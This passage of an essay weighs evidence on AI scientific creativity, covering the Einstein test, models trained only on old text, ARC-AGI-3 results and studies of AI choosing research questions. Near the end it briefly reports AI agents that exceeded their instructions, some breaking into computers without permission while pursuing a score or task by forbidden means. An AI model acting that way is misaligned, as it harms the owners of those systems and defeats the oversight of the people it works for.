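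If the group's findings already contained the main idea and Claude used them, the biology would be just as valuable, but the conjecture would belong to the scientists in Copenhagen. If Claude reached the idea without using what they had told it, the objection would be about who was first, which has no bearing on whether a program can be creative. It isn't clear from the public dispute which of these happened, so the enzyme is poor evidence for or against Deutsch.

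*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes a standard that would prevent such arguments. Under it, researchers would choose an unsolved problem and, before anyone knows the result, record the question, the information available to the system, its configuration and every human contribution. An experiment, observation or formal proof would then decide whether the answer is right. The small test on Erdős's conjectures came close to meeting this standard.

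Another approach is to compare how well a system handles science published before and after its training data ended. *InquiTree* (2026) turned published papers into research tasks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a series of actions. The agents did worse on papers published after their cutoff, and *InquiTree* concludes that current models retrieve and combine knowledge well but can't yet extend it reliably enough to lead research. The full test used only 30 papers, some of the cutoff dates are estimates, and newer papers may simply be harder. *InquiTree* also came out in June 2026, before Astra. Still, we would expect this drop if some of the models' apparent insight is really memory.

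### Models that know nothing after a certain date

At a conference in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis calls this the Einstein test. A model that passed could not have copied the theory from its training text, because the text would predate it. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, thinks today's models would probably fail the test.

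To run the test, researchers have to train a new model from scratch on old text. They can't just tell an ordinary chatbot to forget the last hundred years. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a model of this kind with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but give no results for these.

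They do report a smaller test of originality. The model has never read about digital computers, so they showed it a few short Python programs and asked it to write others. In one case it saw a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it had to write the decoding function. It correctly changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this to suggest that the model understands inverse functions. The success is modest because the researchers count a problem as solved if one of 100 attempts works, and all the correct programs were either single lines or small changes to an example. Performance improved slowly but steadily as the models grew.

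Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something closer to the Einstein test with a model trained on text from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of observations that the physics of the time couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which led towards general relativity. Zhang reports that one of the model's answers described light as breaking up into a large number of independent pulses, which is not far from the idea of light quanta. Most of its attempts failed, and its answers tended to imitate the language of old physics books without explaining how the phenomena were related.

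The training complicates even the good answer. According to the description of one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the developer used reinforcement learning to make the model reason about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, including the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot bodies and radioactive decay. A physicist in 1900 faced hundreds of unexplained observations and didn't know which ones would overturn physics. Someone who knows the later history can pick out the three that did, and making that selection was part of Einstein's work.

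Old knowledge is also hard to isolate. A catalogue may misdate a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction. Levine's model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, although its training text is supposed to end in 1930. The developers also used a modern Claude model to judge its answers in later training, which they admit affects its behaviour.

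*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks its model, TypewriterLM, for such leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If the model correctly answers questions about an event after 1913, later text has probably entered its training data. The paper also measures how surprising each event is to the model. The surprise should rise around the cutoff date, and it does.

Leaks make a success less convincing, but they can't explain the failures. The model's size might explain them, because Levine's model is only as big as the smaller model that failed most of the three-digit additions GPT-3 could do. The quality of the text is also a handicap. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on machine-read scans of old books learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on copies typed by people, or 70% as efficiently after a simple clean-up of the scanned text.

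These problems may become less severe, but the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text. So the Einstein test is unlikely to show what pretraining at 2026 scale could do, and the failures so far are weak evidence of a permanent limit.

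### The argument that language models cannot make the jump

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who led the study of Penrose's chess positions, argues that the limit is permanent for language models of the present design. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a general rule to a case to work out the result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction produces a new hypothesis that would explain what has been observed. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produces a new theory.

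Zahavy's main example is general relativity. Einstein had very few relevant observations, so he can't have inferred the theory from a large number of cases. Nor can he have deduced its basic assumptions, because deduction starts from assumptions. He must therefore have reached them in a third way, which he called a jump. Zahavy accepts that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could probably have derived their consequences.

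This is close to Deutsch's view that explanations begin as guesses, and it has the same gap. Einstein may well have had to guess, but that doesn't show that a trained network can't. A network can propose a hypothesis that its training data neither contain nor imply, as AlphaEvolve's language models do with programs. The harder task is to propose a good one when there is little data to test it against. Zahavy's remedy is to add a model of the physical world learned from more than text, whereas Deutsch thinks the missing part is a theory of creativity.

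The mathematical results also count somewhat against Zahavy's division. A finished proof is a deduction, but finding one takes the heuristics and insight that Feferman described. Mathematicians have to guess which intermediate statements and new concepts will help, and Mullainathan thinks the system that disproved the 80-year-old conjecture did a little of this. No model has yet done the equivalent for a fundamental theory of physics.

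### Working out a goal that nobody has stated

Deutsch thinks creativity evolved for guessing other people's purposes, such as the purpose of the adult making a fire in his prehistoric example. ARC-AGI-3 tests a related ability in a set of interactive environments. GPT-6 Astra's score on it depended heavily on the harness.

Each environment is a small game on a coloured grid. The player can take a few actions but gets no instructions. It has to experiment to find out what the actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. People can solve all the environments. The score also depends on how many actions a program needs compared with people, so a program that wins only after long, aimless exploration gets little credit.

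When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, ARC Prize measured Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness, so this score is comparable with the earlier ones, unlike the 99.9% reported the same day. Marcus could fairly attribute the difference between the two September scores to the harness, but not the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%.

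The results on these games weaken Deutsch's claim more than any other evidence does. In 2019 he wrote that no existing AI could imitate novel complex behaviour. These games give the player nobody to imitate and are much simpler than making a fire, but the player does have to guess a purpose from a few clues and drop the guess if it fails. A program trained on scored attempts can now do this in unfamiliar games. That result would be hard to explain if training to an objective worked only by confining a program to ideas that serve a known goal, as in Deutsch's account of chess engines.

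Deutsch could reply that a hidden goal is still somebody else's goal, because the designer of each game decided what counts as winning and the player only has to discover it. In the podcast with Sana, he contrasted gardening with adding 357 and 753, which he called mindless because the objective is well defined. A gardener has no fixed idea of the finished garden and keeps guessing what it should be while working on it. ARC-AGI-3 falls between the two. It shows that a program can discover an aim it didn't start with, but no program can do well on it by inventing a better one. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

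### Choosing problems

People still choose most of the problems that AI systems work on, even at the companies that use them most. In "Research acceleration" (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities". This describes how OpenAI divides the work, so it doesn't show what the system would do if the company let it choose its own problems.

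Research requires many smaller choices even after someone has set the question. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but part of what the agents lacked may be the criticism that a fixed scorer can't supply, such as noticing that an experiment doesn't answer the question.

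Researchers have also tried to test directly how well AI systems choose research questions. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had AI systems propose astronomy questions as if from a past date, then compared them with what astronomers later published. Between 92% and 98% of the time, one system, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, chose topics that later papers took up. But its questions were so broad that later work could hardly avoid them, averaging only about 1.1 out of 3 for specificity.

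A valuable question often challenges something that everyone assumes. Only 2 of the system's 200 questions led to cases where later research overturned such an assumption. Both were set in 2010, and GPT-4.1's training data certainly covered what happened afterward. A differently designed system in the same study produced 20 such cases, including 5 for a period after the model's training data ended. The ability to ask good questions therefore seems to depend heavily on how people set up the system. GPT-4.1 was also already an old model when the study came out. But even the better system was looking for questions because researchers had told it to.

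It is hard to test directly whether a machine can choose its own problems. The best standard for judging a machine's discovery is to fix the question beforehand, but then the machine doesn't choose the problem. If researchers instead tell a model to work on whatever it finds interesting, its choice is still a response to an instruction. Deutsch illustrated this paradox in 2019 by imagining disobedience as a compulsory school subject with an exam at the end of term.

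Some AI agents have exceeded their instructions, in a few cases by breaking into computers without permission. In most known cases, the agents seem to have been pursuing a score or an assigned task by forbidden means. Deutsch has in mind a program that questions the task itself because it has thought of something better to do.

Developers also have good reasons not to build such a program. They train models to do what users ask, so a model that waits for a task shows little about what different training could produce. Growing capability has not tested this part of Deutsch's claim. Choosing one's own problem may also matter less to discovery than he thinks. Doctoral students often get their problems from a supervisor, and some still find new explanations. If a program did the same with quantum gravity, it would fail the part of Altman's test about choosing the problem, but Deutsch would have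 to explain how training to a fixed objective had produced a new explanation.
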